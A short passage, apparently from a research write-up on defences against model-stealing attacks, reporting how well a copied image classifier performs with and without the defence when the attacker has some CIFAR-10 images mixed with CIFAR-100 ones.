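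The defence was also tested against attackers who had some relevant pictures. With 5,000 CIFAR-10 images mixed into the CIFAR-100 ones, the copy reached 89.4% accuracy without the defence and 27.5% with it. But a copy trained on the 5,000 CIFAR-10 images alone reached 70.5%. With the defence in place, adding the unrelated pictures therefore made the copy less accurate, but the attacker could leave them out and still get three quarters of the victim's accuracy.
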